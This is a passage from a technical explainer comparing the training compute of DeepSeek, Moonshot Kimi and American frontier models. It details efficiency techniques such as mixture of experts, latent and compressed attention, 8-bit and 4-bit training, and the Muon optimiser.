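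Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found much larger gaps by comparing V3 with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which used 115 times as much training compute and cost 63 times as much. The figures for GPT-4.5, 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP and $340 million, come from Epoch AI's records. Du attributes the cost gap to V3's mixture-of-experts design, because American and Chinese developers paid about the same per operation. The similar prices suggest that the gap comes from the number of operations, but they don't explain why OpenAI used so many for GPT-4.5. It may have been trying to build a much more capable model.

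The three comparisons differ in how well they match V3:

| | Llama 3.1 405B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap with V3 | 11 times the GPU-hours | 4 to 9 times the cost | 115 times the FLOP, 63 times the cost |
| Source of the figure | Meta's published GPU-hours | Amodei's rough statement | Outside estimate |
| Stages and hourly price | Hours published, so any price can be applied | Unknown | Assumed |
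| Chip and number format | Same generation, 16-bit | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Timing | 5 months earlier | 7 to 10 months earlier | 2 months later |
| Capability | V3 stronger | V3 weaker, especially at coding | Not matched |

### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic revealed that outsiders had been overestimating its training compute. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, had just published the company's record of how well its base models predict text (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The Chinese technology outlet Synced (机器之心) covers the disclosure in detail in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 FLOP each, and many with considerably less. Kaplan attributed recent gains in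 capability more to better algorithms than to larger training runs.

Anthropic gave no totals for individual models. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the limit covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov, who estimates model sizes from public information, pointed out that "most" leaves room for exceptions. He thought Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26, and probably Opus 5.5 too.

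The disclosure also served a political purpose. Several American laws use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to define frontier models, and Anthropic has argued since June 2026 that it should be lowered to 10^25. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects the change to affect it more than most developers, because it believes it trains models more efficiently than they do. Anthropic has no access to the other developers' data, so that belief is hard to check.

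Nesov's revision of his own estimate shows how easily such figures go wrong. He had thought that the Opus 4 models had about 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per active parameter, which gives 3 × 10^26 FLOP by the rule of six. After the disclosure he suggested 450 billion and 60, which cuts the estimate by a factor of four, to 7.3 × 10^25. He also now thinks Anthropic trained in 16-bit rather than 8-bit numbers. Two runs with the same FLOP total could take very different amounts of chip time if they used different number formats. Nesov notes that Nvidia's new Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit.

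The disclosure concerns a different company, so it is a reason for caution about the GPT-4.5 estimate but does not correct it. The estimate is still much less certain than V3's total, because OpenAI has disclosed neither the number of active parameters nor the number of training tokens. If the estimate were too high by the same factor of four, the 115-fold gap would shrink to about 29-fold. But it could also be roughly right, especially if Anthropic trains more efficiently than OpenAI.

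A Claude model trained below the limit of 10^26 FLOP used at most 30 times as much compute as V3, and at most about 10 times as much as the pretraining of DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The gap is smaller for the models that used considerably less than the limit. Some of these models were at the frontier when Anthropic released them, so a leading American developer has evidently found large efficiency gains of its own.

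Those gains have not made Anthropic's research cheap. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported that the company's compute bill was $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, most of it for research and development and less than a third for serving customers. At V3's speed and price, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $160 million, so five such runs in those six months would have accounted for less than a fifth of the research and development spending.

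## Design experiments: models that need less computation and memory

V3 uses one-eleventh as much arithmetic as Llama 3.1 405B, mainly because of its design. DeepSeek and Moonshot have since used new designs to reduce the computing resources needed to process long texts. The best evidence for a design is an ablation, in which researchers train two models on the same data, one with a feature and one without it. Finished models from different companies also differ in their data and training methods, so it is hard to attribute a saving to any one cause.

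### Mixture of experts

In a dense transformer, every token passes through the whole feed-forward step in every layer. In 58 of V3's 61 layers, a router instead chooses from 256 routed experts, and there is also one shared expert:

1. The router compares the token's list of numbers with a learned list for each routed expert, which gives every expert a score between 0 and 1.
2. It selects the eight experts with the highest scores.
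3. Those eight process the token, and so does the shared expert, which every token uses.
4. The layer adds the results together, giving more weight to the routed experts with higher scores.

If x is the token's list of numbers and sᵢ is the score of expert i, the calculation is:

output = x + shared expert(x) + Σ gᵢ × expertᵢ(x), where gᵢ = sᵢ ÷ (sum of the eight selected scores)

The dimensions given in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* imply 44 million parameters per expert. Each token uses nine experts in each of the 58 layers, which adds up to about 23 billion parameters. Attention and the other parts that every token uses make up the rest of the 37 billion. If every token went through every expert, V3 would need 18 times as much arithmetic.

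DeepSeek had tested this version of the design a year earlier. In *DeepSeekMoE*, Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) started from GShard, an older design that sent each token to 2 of 16 experts. They thought such large experts would each have to cover unrelated subjects, and that several would waste space learning the same common knowledge. They therefore split each expert into four and sent each token to 8 of the 64 smaller experts. The amount of computation stays the same, but the number of possible combinations of experts rises from 120 to 4.4 billion. They also made one of the eight a shared expert that every token uses, which could store the common knowledge once.

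Dai and colleagues' first models had 2 billion parameters, 0.3 billion of them active, and trained on 100 billion tokens. On the Pile, a varied collection of text, the new design had a loss (prediction error) of 1.808, against 1.867 for GShard with the same amount of arithmetic. GShard needed experts 1.5 times as large to match that. They also trained a dense model of about the same total size, whose loss should be the lowest that any mixture of experts of that size can reach. Its loss was 1.806, but it needed 5.7 times as much arithmetic, so leaving seven eighths of the expert parameters unused on each token barely raised the new design's loss.

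They then compared larger models with dense models that DeepSeek had already trained:

| Mixture of experts | Dense model | Arithmetic compared with the dense model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | Same total size | 17% | Almost the same loss |
| 16 billion | DeepSeek 7B | 40.5% | Similar overall, better at recalling facts, worse at exams |
| 145 billion (preliminary) | DeepSeek 67B | 28.5%, possibly 18.2% | Similar overall |

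The 16-billion-parameter model is the most informative of these because it was much larger than the first and trained on the same 2 trillion tokens as the dense model DeepSeek 7B. It scored 64.8% on the trivia test TriviaQA, against 59.7% for the dense model, but 45.0% on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, against 48.2%. It also did worse on two Chinese exams. The saving of about 2.5 times is therefore an average over tasks, and it would have been smaller for a developer who cared mostly about exam questions. The percentages in the table aren't evidence of a trend with size, because the dense models were not chosen in the same way. One had the same total number of parameters as the model it was compared with, while the others had less than half as many.

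The comparison of V3 with Llama fits these results, although it isn't an ablation. In DeepSeek's tests, V3's base model predicted ordinary text almost as well as Llama's despite the difference in computation, needing 0.548 bits for each byte of the Pile to Llama's 0.542. V3's larger lead in mathematics and coding may come more from its training data, which DeepSeek had deliberately made richer in both.

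The case for the shared expert is weaker than the case for small experts. When Dai and colleagues switched off the shared expert in a trained model and used an extra routed expert instead, the loss rose from 1.808 to 2.414. This shows that the trained model relied on its shared expert, but a model trained without one might have learned to compensate. According to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has no shared expert and routes each token to 8 of 128 small experts.

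### The price in memory and communication

A mixture of experts reduces computation but not memory. At one byte per parameter, V3 takes up 671 GB, so a provider needs at least nine 80 GB chips to hold it. A dense model with 37 billion parameters would fit on one.

Serving many users at once also helps less than it does with a dense model. If a provider is generating one token each for 100 users, each load of a dense model's parameters serves all 100. V3 uses only 8 of 256 routed experts per token, so if the router spreads its choices evenly, each expert serves about three of the users. Together they still need about 96% of the experts, so the chips have to load nearly the whole model. The provider would need 32 times as many users at once to get as much use out of each load as with a dense model. A mixture of experts is therefore much cheaper for a busy service than for a company running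 its own copy for a few employees.

The chips also have to send tokens to one another, because the experts are spread across them, and this can use up part of the theoretical saving. V2, the predecessor of V3, has 21 billion active parameters, so by the rule of six it needs 69% less arithmetic per token than the dense DeepSeek 67B, but DeepSeek reported that it cost only 42.5% less to train. V2's chips must have done little more than half as much counted arithmetic per hour as the 67B model's, most likely because of communication and the smaller matrices. The saving was still large, especially as V2 was the stronger model.

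Moonshot has gone further by adding experts while using a smaller share of them for each token. K2 selects eight of its 384 routed experts, or 2.1%. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a set of notes on the model, reports Moonshot's finding that adding experts at a fixed amount of compute consistently lowered the loss. K3 selects 16 of 896, or 1.8%, according to the model card Moonshot published under its Kimi brand. K3 also shortens the list of numbers representing each token from 7,168 to 3,584 before the routed experts process it, which halves the size of each expert and the amount of data sent between chips.

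*The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* points out that as the number of experts grows, the router has more scores to calculate and each expert receives fewer tokens at a time. Fewer tokens mean smaller matrices, which chips multiply inefficiently, so reducing the arithmetic further may not make training any faster.

### Load balancing and multi-token prediction

Without correction, a router tends to favour a few experts. They get more training than the others, which makes the router favour them even more, and the chips that hold them become a bottleneck. The usual remedy adds a penalty for uneven use to the training objective. But a strong penalty makes the model worse, because it pushes tokens towards experts that suit them less well.

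DeepSeek used a simpler correction in V3. Each expert has a bias, bᵢ, and the router selects the eight experts with the highest sᵢ + bᵢ. After each training step, the bias goes down by 0.001 if the expert received too many tokens and up by 0.001 if it received too few. The bias affects only this selection, and the weights given to the experts' outputs still depend on the original scores, sᵢ.

DeepSeek compared this method with the penalty on models of 15.7 billion and 228.7 billion parameters. On the coding test HumanEval, the larger model scored 46.3% with the method and 40.2% with the penalty, a difference of only about ten correct answers because the test has 164 problems. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was also higher with the method, at 74.5% compared with 70.7%, but its MMLU score was lower, at 67.2% compared with 68.3%. Its prediction error on the Pile was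 less than 1% lower with the method.

A further experiment suggests that the bias isn't essential. In DeepSeek's models of 1 billion parameters, the loss was 2.258 with a penalty that required balance within each text, and 2.253 with either the bias or a penalty that required balance only across a whole batch of texts. The benefit seems to come from letting a single text use the experts unevenly, so that a page of computer code, say, can go mostly to experts that have specialised in code. Another developer could probably get the same gain by applying the old penalty across whole batches.

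Moonshot found a load-balancing penalty hard to tune with K3's 896 experts. It also replaced DeepSeek's small fixed adjustments to each expert's bias. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* explains that K3 calculates the bias directly from the distribution of the expert's scores, so it reacts faster when the load changes.

Multi-token prediction is meant to help a model learn more from the same text. At each position, V3 predicts the next token, and a small extra module predicts the one after it. DeepSeek again compared models of two sizes with and without the technique. In the larger model, it raised the HumanEval score from 44.5% to 53.7% and GSM8K from 72.3% to 74.0%, while MMLU fell from 67.5% to 66.6%. The error on the Pile hardly changed, from 0.658 to 0.657. The method therefore seems to help with some tasks, especially coding, rather than with prediction in general. DeepSeek can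 discard the extra module after training, so it adds nothing to the cost of serving. Alternatively, the module can be kept to guess a token ahead, which speeds up generation when the main model confirms the guess.

### Latent attention and the KV cache

None of these methods reduces the KV cache, the record of keys and values that the chip reads for every new token. In the original form of attention, each layer has many heads, which extract different information from the earlier text, and each head stores its own key and value for every token. V3 has 128 heads per layer. Each value contains 128 numbers, as does the main part of each key, so without compression V3 would have to store 32,768 numbers per token in every layer.

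Many developers reduce this with grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one key and one value. Llama 3.1 405B has eight shared sets, so it stores 2,048 numbers per layer. DeepSeek's method, multi-head latent attention, compresses the keys and values of all the heads together:

c = W_down × h

keys = W_K × c

values = W_V × c

Here h is the token's list of 7,168 numbers, and c, the latent vector, has 512. The model learns the matrices W_down, W_K and W_V in training. The server stores c and can recover the keys and values from it. It also stores 64 numbers that record the token's position, for a total of 576 per layer.

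At two bytes per number, the cache for each token is:

V3: 61 layers × 576 × 2 bytes = 70,272 bytes, or about 70 KB

Llama 3.1 405B: 126 layers × 2,048 × 2 bytes = 516,096 bytes, or about 516 KB

A text of 131,072 tokens therefore takes up about 9 GB in V3 and 68 GB in Llama, enough to nearly fill an 80 GB chip. DeepSeek compares the same two models in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) to show the benefit of latent attention. But the smaller entries account for a factor of 3.6 in the 7.3-fold difference, and the other factor of 2.1 arises because V3 has about half as many layers.

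The server doesn't need to rebuild the old keys each time. To measure how relevant an earlier token is, a head multiplies its query, a list of numbers describing what information would be relevant, by that token's key. The key is W_K × c, so the server can combine the query with W_K once and then compare the result directly with every stored c. This takes more arithmetic, because each comparison involves 576 numbers instead of 192, but it is worthwhile when memory speed is the bottleneck, as it usually is when a model writes an answer.

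DeepSeek reported that V2, the first model with latent attention, needed 93.3% less cache than DeepSeek 67B and could generate up to 5.76 times as many tokens per second. Latent attention accounts for only part of these gains. V2 stores 34,560 numbers per token across its 60 layers, 82% fewer than the 194,560 that DeepSeek 67B stores across 95. The rest of the cache reduction came from storing each number in about 6 bits instead of 16, which DeepSeek could in principle have tried on the older model too. V2's smaller number of active parameters also contributed to the increase in speed.

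*MLAfication* (2026) shows more clearly how latent attention alone affects speed, because it converts existing models from grouped-query attention and measures them before and after. With a latent vector of 512 numbers and no change in number format, the converted models generated between 1.03 and 1.55 times as many tokens per second. With 128 numbers, they generated between 1.48 and 3.66 times as many. Shrinking the cache several-fold doesn't increase speed by the same factor, since the chips still have to load the parameters.

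The effect also depends on the length of the text. At 4,096 tokens, V3's cache is about 0.3 GB, less than 1% of the 37 GB of parameters that a chip must load to write a token for a single user. At 131,072 tokens, the cache is a quarter of the size of those parameters.

### Reading less of the earlier text

Latent attention makes each entry in the cache smaller, but the chip still reads the entries for all the earlier tokens. DeepSeek's V3.2 reads only a selection. For every new token, a small scoring network called the indexer compares it with each earlier token:

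score = Σ w × max(0, q · k)

Each of the indexer's heads multiplies a short query, q, from the new token by a short key, k, from an earlier token. It ignores negative results and applies a weight, w, to the rest. The full attention step then reads only the tokens with the highest scores. The indexer still has to check every earlier token, and the server has to keep every token's entry because a later token might need it.

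V4 deals with both problems by merging neighbouring tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* describes two forms of attention, which alternate through most of the network. Compressed sparse attention turns every four tokens into one entry, and the indexer then selects from these entries. Each entry is a weighted average over eight tokens, the four it stands for and the four before them, so neighbouring entries overlap. Heavily compressed attention turns every 128 tokens into one entry and reads all the entries. In both forms, the model can also read the most recent tokens uncompressed, since these are usually the most relevant.

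In the smaller V4-Flash, 21 layers select 512 entries each and another 20 read the 128-to-1 cache, according to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026). For a text of 1,048,576 tokens, ordinary attention would read more than a million entries in every layer. Each layer in the first group stores 262,144 entries and reads 512 of them, while each layer in the second stores and reads 8,192.

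DeepSeek estimates that with a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's arithmetic for each new token and 10% of its cache. For V4-Flash, the figures are 10% and 7%. Counting cache entries gives a rough check of the V4-Pro estimate. About half of its 61 layers keep one entry for every four tokens and the rest keep one for every 128, or about 7.7 entries per token in total. V3.2 keeps 61 per token, so V4-Pro stores about 13% as many, and smaller or less precise entries could explain the rest of the reduction. The arithmetic figures are also estimates from the design, not measurements of speed.

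On short texts, V4-Pro has no such advantage. It has 49 billion active parameters, against 37 billion in V3.2, so leaving attention aside it needs about 98 billion FLOP per token and V3.2 needs 74 billion. With a few hundred tokens of text, attention adds little to either total, and V4-Pro does about a third more work. With a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% as much computation as V3.2. Since V4-Pro needs at least 98 billion FLOP per token, V3.2 must need at least 363 billion, of which at least about four fifths is attention, the part that V4 reduces. The headline figure of 27% therefore applies to large document collections and long programming tasks, not to short questions.

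Compression can also lose information, particularly when 128 tokens share one entry. A Hugging Face post, also titled *DeepSeek-V4*, reports that V4-Pro's accuracy on MRCR stayed above 0.82 up to 256,000 tokens but fell to 0.59 at a million. MRCR tests whether a model can find the right one of eight similar items in a long text. DeepSeek says that V4-Pro still did better than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on academic tests with texts of a million tokens. It is unclear how much of the decline is due to compression, because models with ordinary attention also get worse as texts get longer. Measuring the effect of compression would require a second model with the same training and no compression, which would be very expensive to run at a million tokens.

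DeepSeek has continued in the same direction. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) presents a 40-layer model that uses a revised form of compressed sparse attention in all but two layers, both in the first half.

### Kimi K3's attention layers

Moonshot took a different approach in K3, where 69 of the 93 layers have no growing cache at all. These layers use Kimi Delta Attention, a form of linear attention, so called because its total work grows in proportion to the length of the text. Each head keeps a single table of 128 × 128 numbers, as *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* describes, and updates it with every token:

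new table = faded table + β × key × (new value − value already stored under that key)

The model first fades the old contents, at a separate rate for each row of the table. It then looks up what the table holds under the new token's key and writes in the difference between that and the token's new value, with β controlling the size of the correction. This lets it correct an outdated fact instead of adding a new one to it. The fading also carries information about the order of the tokens, so K3 doesn't need separate position codes.

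A fixed-size table can't keep an exact record of a long text. Moonshot therefore put a layer of latent attention after every three layers of the new kind, so the model can still look up individual tokens. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and MiniMax's M1 also mix linear and ordinary attention.

The 24 latent-attention layers each store 576 numbers per token. Together they take up 27,648 bytes per token, the figure that *NVFP4-MLA* (2026) gives for K3 before further compression. If K3's linear layers have 96 heads each, like the rest of the model, their tables take up another 0.2 GB, however long the text is.

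| Model | Cache per token | Cache for 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 516 KB | 68 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70 KB | 9.2 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 28 KB, plus 0.2 GB of tables | 3.8 GB |

K3's memory saving also disappears on short texts. The tables in each linear layer hold about 1.6 million numbers, as many as latent attention would store for 2,700 tokens, so on shorter texts they take up more memory than the cache they replace. At a million tokens, K3 needs about 29 GB, while latent attention in all 93 layers would need 112 GB.

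Tests by another developer suggest that Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention improves on an earlier form of linear attention. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes replacing Gated DeltaNet, the linear attention used in Qwen3-Next, with Kimi Delta Attention in models of 5 billion to 15 billion parameters. The loss fell by about 0.02, and scores rose by two to six points in mathematics and by five points on the MMLU-Pro exam. The tests don't show how Kimi Delta Attention compares with full attention, or how much compute it saves.

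### Attention residuals and the 2.5-fold claim

K3's other new feature changes how information moves between layers. In a standard transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, and the next layer receives the total. By the ninetieth layer, the output of any one early layer is a small part of a large sum. Attention residuals let each layer choose how much of each earlier output to use. *Depth Memory* (2026) sets out the formula:

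input to a layer = Σ αᵢ × vᵢ, with αᵢ proportional to exp(q · kᵢ)

The vᵢ are the token's original list and the outputs of the earlier layers. The kᵢ are the same lists scaled to a standard size, and q is a list of numbers the layer learns in training. The weights αᵢ add up to one. Keeping every earlier output would take a lot of memory, so K3 groups its layers into seven blocks of 12 and one of 9, and uses one combined output for each completed block.

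DeepSeek changed the same part of the network in V4, widening the running total into several parallel lists and letting the model mix them between layers. Unrestricted mixing often made training unstable in deep networks, so DeepSeek required the mixing matrix to have no negative entries and each of its rows and columns to add up to one. This constraint stops the signal from growing as it passes through the layers.

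Other researchers have built on Moonshot's idea. *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) tests a variant that ran faster than Moonshot's version and, in a model with 7.6 billion parameters, reduced perplexity (a measure of prediction error) by 8.2% compared with the standard design. The idea therefore seems to work outside Moonshot, at least in models much smaller than K3, and K3's version may not be the best.

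Moonshot's claim of a 2.5-fold gain covers much more than these two features. In its launch post, the company attributes the gain to the new attention, the attention residuals, the sparser mixture of experts, and better training methods and data. It calls the measure "overall scaling efficiency", which DeepLearning.AI's article *kimi k3 reveals how a giant frontier ai model works* explains as how much the model improves for a given amount of compute. The figure therefore measures training efficiency and excludes the savings on long texts when the model is in use.

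K2, the baseline for the claim, came out a year before K3. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a sparse mixture of experts with latent attention similar to V3's. K2 has 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which by the rule of six is about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. If the gain is the same at that size, Moonshot could now reach K2's level with about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. That is a substantial improvement for one year, but smaller than the fourfold annual reduction in compute for a given capability that Amodei guessed.

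A developer who copied K3's published architecture would get only part of the 2.5-fold gain, because some of it comes from Moonshot's data and training methods. A developer who had already improved on K2's design in other ways would probably gain even less.

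## Engineering measurements under hardware limits

Reducing arithmetic lowers the cost of training only if the chips stay busy, and Chinese developers have had to keep them busy on restricted hardware. The United States limited exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 for the Chinese market. A year later the US government barred exports of the H800 to China. That left Chinese companies with weaker Nvidia chips, such as the H20, and Huawei's Ascend series.

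The H800 runs language-model calculations as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. DeepSeek explains in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that Nvidia cut the speed of NVLink, which connects the eight chips in a machine, from 900 to 400 GB a second in both directions combined "for regulatory compliance". In practice, a chip can send about 160 GB a second to others in its machine and about 40 GB a second to chips in other machines. DeepSeek's network could have connected 16,384 chips, but the company installed only about 2,000, citing policy and regulatory constraints.

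### Why slow links hurt a mixture of experts

In every mixture-of-experts layer, each token's list of numbers has to travel to the chips that hold its chosen experts, and the results have to travel back. *DeepSeek-V4* gives a simple way to calculate whether the links can keep up. Sending a token to one expert takes one byte for each number in the list, and returning the result takes two. For each of those numbers, the expert performs six operations multiplied by its width, the length of the list it works with internally. The length of the token's own list cancels out:

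operations per byte = 6 × expert width ÷ 3 = 2 × expert width

V3's experts have a width of 2,048, which gives 4,096 operations per byte. At its nominal speed of 50 GB a second, a network card can therefore supply data for about 205 trillion operations a second, a fifth of the H800's 16-bit peak. Smaller experts tighten this limit, because halving the width halves the work a chip can do for each byte it receives.

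DeepSeek estimated that V3 would spend about as much time communicating as computing. A chip that did these one after the other would leave its arithmetic units idle half the time.

### How DeepSeek kept the chips busy

DeepSeek first reduced the network traffic. It spread each layer's 256 routed experts over eight machines and limited each token to experts on at most four of them. A token crosses the slow network once for each machine, and NVLink then copies it to the right chips. If experts were chosen evenly and without this limit, a token's eight experts would be on 5.3 machines on average, so the limit removes at least about a quarter of the network traffic. It also prevents some tokens from using their eight highest-scoring experts.

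DeepSeek then used a schedule called DualPipe to overlap most of the remaining communication with computation. V3's layers are divided among 16 groups of chips, which pass their results from one group to the next. DualPipe pairs a batch of tokens going forwards through the layers with another going backwards, the pass that calculates how to adjust the model's weights. While the chips compute on one batch, they send and receive data for the other. If communication and computation take equally long, perfect overlap doubles the speed.

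Processors still sit idle while the pipeline fills and empties. DeepSeek measured 2.1 seconds of this idle time in a 19.9-second training step. DualPipe reduces it by feeding batches in from both ends, which requires two copies of the model's parameters. But *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) points out that feeding from both ends turned out to be unnecessary, so other developers can use a simpler version that needs less memory.

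Moving the data also takes up part of the chip. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, DeepSeek reserved 20 of the H800's 132 processor blocks (15%) for communication. The arithmetic units in those blocks sat almost unused, and DeepSeek asked chip makers to build separate hardware for communication.

Some of these methods are of little use to a developer with better hardware. DeepSeek dropped the limit on how many machines each token could be sent to in V4, after redesigning how it divided the work. It also calculated that communication would limit V3 to 67 tokens a second per user on DeepSeek's own network, but to about 1,200 on Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which links 72 chips at 900 GB a second. Both figures are theoretical, but links that fast would leave much less communication time to hide.

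DeepSeek's network design is worth more to larger developers. It splits the network into eight parallel planes, which lets two layers of switches connect up to 16,384 chips at about $4,390 per chip. A conventional three-layer network costs about $7,500 per chip, so the design would save around $51 million on a full-size cluster. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips for V3, and an ordinary two-layer network can connect that many for the same $4,390 per chip, so the new design saved it nothing at that size.

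### Training with 8-bit and 4-bit numbers

The H800 can multiply 8-bit numbers up to twice as fast as 16-bit ones, but an 8-bit format can represent at most 256 distinct values. Software normally scales a whole matrix so that its largest entry just fits the format's range. If one entry is unusually large, this scaling brings the others so close to zero that many round to the same value.

DeepSeek gave each small group of numbers its own scale, so an outlier affected only its own group. Each group held 128 numbers for the data passing through the model and a 128 × 128 block for the parameters. DeepSeek found that the chip kept only about 14 bits of precision when it added up the products. In a test that added 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2%. DeepSeek therefore moved the partial sum to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products. It kept attention, the routers and a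 few other sensitive parts in 16-bit or 32-bit numbers.

To test 8-bit training, DeepSeek trained two models, of about 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, on roughly a trillion tokens each, once with 8-bit numbers and once with 16-bit. The 8-bit loss stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit loss. At a loss of 2, the difference is at most 0.005, about as large as the benefit DeepSeek found from its better load-balancing method. The result is good evidence for models of those sizes, but V3 was nearly three times as large as the bigger test model and trained on almost 15 times as many tokens. DeepSeek did not train a 16-bit copy of V3 for comparison, which would have cost millions of dollars.

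*To FP8 and Back Again* (2024), a study of how low precision affects training stability, took DeepSeek's custom software as a sign that earlier 8-bit methods had not been stable enough to save money. It also warned that new methods might work only with the designs and settings used to develop them. One part of DeepSeek's method, scaling numbers in small groups, has become easier to copy because Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips support it directly.

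The speed gain from 8-bit training is less certain than the small loss in accuracy. V3's chips only matched the pace of Meta's 16-bit training, so communication and other overheads must have absorbed much of the theoretical doubling in speed. The 8-bit format also halved the data sent to the model's experts.

In V4, DeepSeek cut the experts' parameters to four bits each, introducing the format in post-training so that the model could adapt to the rounding. Current chips multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers, so the gain for now is in memory, though DeepSeek expects future chips could do the mixed multiplication a third more efficiently. V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters would take up 1.6 TB at eight bits each. Using four bits halves the space for the experts, which hold most of the parameters, so the chip has less to load for each new token.

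DeepSeek extended the format to the KV cache in its next model. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, 4-bit storage caused only a marginal loss of quality. Storing entries in 4 bits and sharing them between layers reduced the main cache to 890 bytes per token, a quarter of the size in V4-Flash.

### Later systems at DeepSeek and Moonshot

V4 overlaps communication and computation more finely than V3. DeepSeek wrote a single chip program that runs an entire mixture-of-experts layer, processing the experts in waves. While the chip computes one wave, it receives the tokens for the next and sends back the results of the previous one. In tests on Nvidia and Huawei chips, the program ran 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as a well-optimised version with separate programs, and up to 1.96 times as fast on small batches. These figures are for generating text, so they don't show how much time DeepSeek saved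 in pretraining. V4-Pro's experts are also wider than V3's, with a width of 3,072, so each byte sent supports 1.5 times as much arithmetic.

Moonshot faced the same problems on a larger scale with K3. At two bytes each, its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 5.56 TB before counting working data. Tencent Tech describes K3's Unified Activation Manager, which handles intermediate results that training reuses in the backward pass through the layers. Depending on the result, the system keeps it on the GPU, moves it to CPU memory, compresses it to eight bits, or discards it and recalculates it later.

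Moonshot also built MoonEP, a communication library designed to stay efficient when some experts receive many more tokens than others. The K3 release announcement lists MoonEP among the reasons for the 2.5-fold gain in training efficiency. This is slightly puzzling because the gain is per unit of compute, and a communication library saves time without changing the amount of arithmetic. Moonshot may be measuring compute in chip time, in which case a developer whose communication was already efficient would gain less.

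### The Muon optimiser

Both companies have also changed the optimiser, the algorithm that decides how far to adjust each parameter after an error. V3 used AdamW, the usual choice, which scales the adjustment for each parameter separately. Muon works on a whole matrix of adjustments at once. Such a matrix usually pushes strongly in a few directions and weakly in many others, and Muon makes all the pushes equally strong. Any matrix M can be written as

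M = U Σ Vᵀ

where U and V describe the directions and Σ contains their strengths. Muon replaces Σ with ones, leaving U Vᵀ. An exact calculation would be slow, so DeepSeek approximates the result with ten rounds of matrix multiplication.

Moonshot reported in 2025 that Muon needed about half as much compute as AdamW to reach the same loss. DeepSeek credits Muon more generally with faster learning and more stable training. The stability claim is hard to assess by comparing DeepSeek's own models. V4 had repeated loss spikes with Muon, and V3 had no irrecoverable ones with AdamW, but V4 was also larger and differed in many other ways.

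Independent tests found a smaller benefit. In 2025, Wen, Hall, Ma and Liang of Stanford University compared AdamW with other optimisers after carefully tuning each one. The best Muon-type optimisers were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models of 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast on models of 1.2 billion. Other studies may have found larger gains partly because they tuned AdamW poorly. If the benefit kept shrinking as models grew, little would be left at the size of V4 or K3, but nobody has published such a careful comparison at that scale.

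Muon is also harder to run on many chips because it needs each whole matrix, whereas AdamW can work on pieces split anywhere. *Dion3* (2026), which proposes a cheaper alternative, attributes Moonshot's success partly to circumstances that suited Muon. Moonshot's model consisted mostly of small expert matrices, its way of dividing the work already spread Muon's calculations across the chips, and older versions of common training software happened to store the data conveniently. DeepSeek had to write its own scheme for assigning matrices to chips, in which some chips repeat the same calculation. A developer with a different design could lose part of Muon's benefit to this extra work.

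### Why utilisation figures are hard to compare

Utilisation should show how well all this engineering works, but a single run can have several utilisation figures. DeepSeek measured V3's training speed at 272.8 billion tokens a day. That works out at 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, the same rate as in its published budget. The utilisation depends on which operations the analyst counts:

| Training run | Operations counted | Share of 16-bit peak |
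|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Active parameters only, by the rule of six | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | The above, plus attention to earlier tokens | 39% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | The above, plus attention to later tokens, which the model never uses | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Active parameters only, by the rule of six | 33% |
| ByteDance's MegaScale | ByteDance's own count | 55% |

Measured against the chip's 8-bit peak, V3's 39% becomes 19%. Neither peak is quite right, because V3 used both formats.

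ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, published MegaScale's 55% figure in 2024 for a dense model of 175 billion parameters on 12,288 chips. These were older Nvidia chips with a peak of 312 trillion operations a second, so 55% of that is about 170 trillion, half of V3's speed per chip. Slower chips are easier to keep busy, and so are dense models, because they don't have to send tokens to experts.

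V3 and Llama have similar utilisation but very different training costs, so high utilisation doesn't mean that training is cheap. Utilisation is most useful for comparing two versions of the same system, as DeepSeek did when it tested its new network against a more conventional one and found almost no difference.

### Huawei's Ascend chips

DeepSeek's December 2026 operating data for V4.1 Flash come from Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips. According to the Chinese news report *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (凤凰网, 2026), 97.2% of input tokens were already in the cache, so an average request contained only about 2,800 new tokens.

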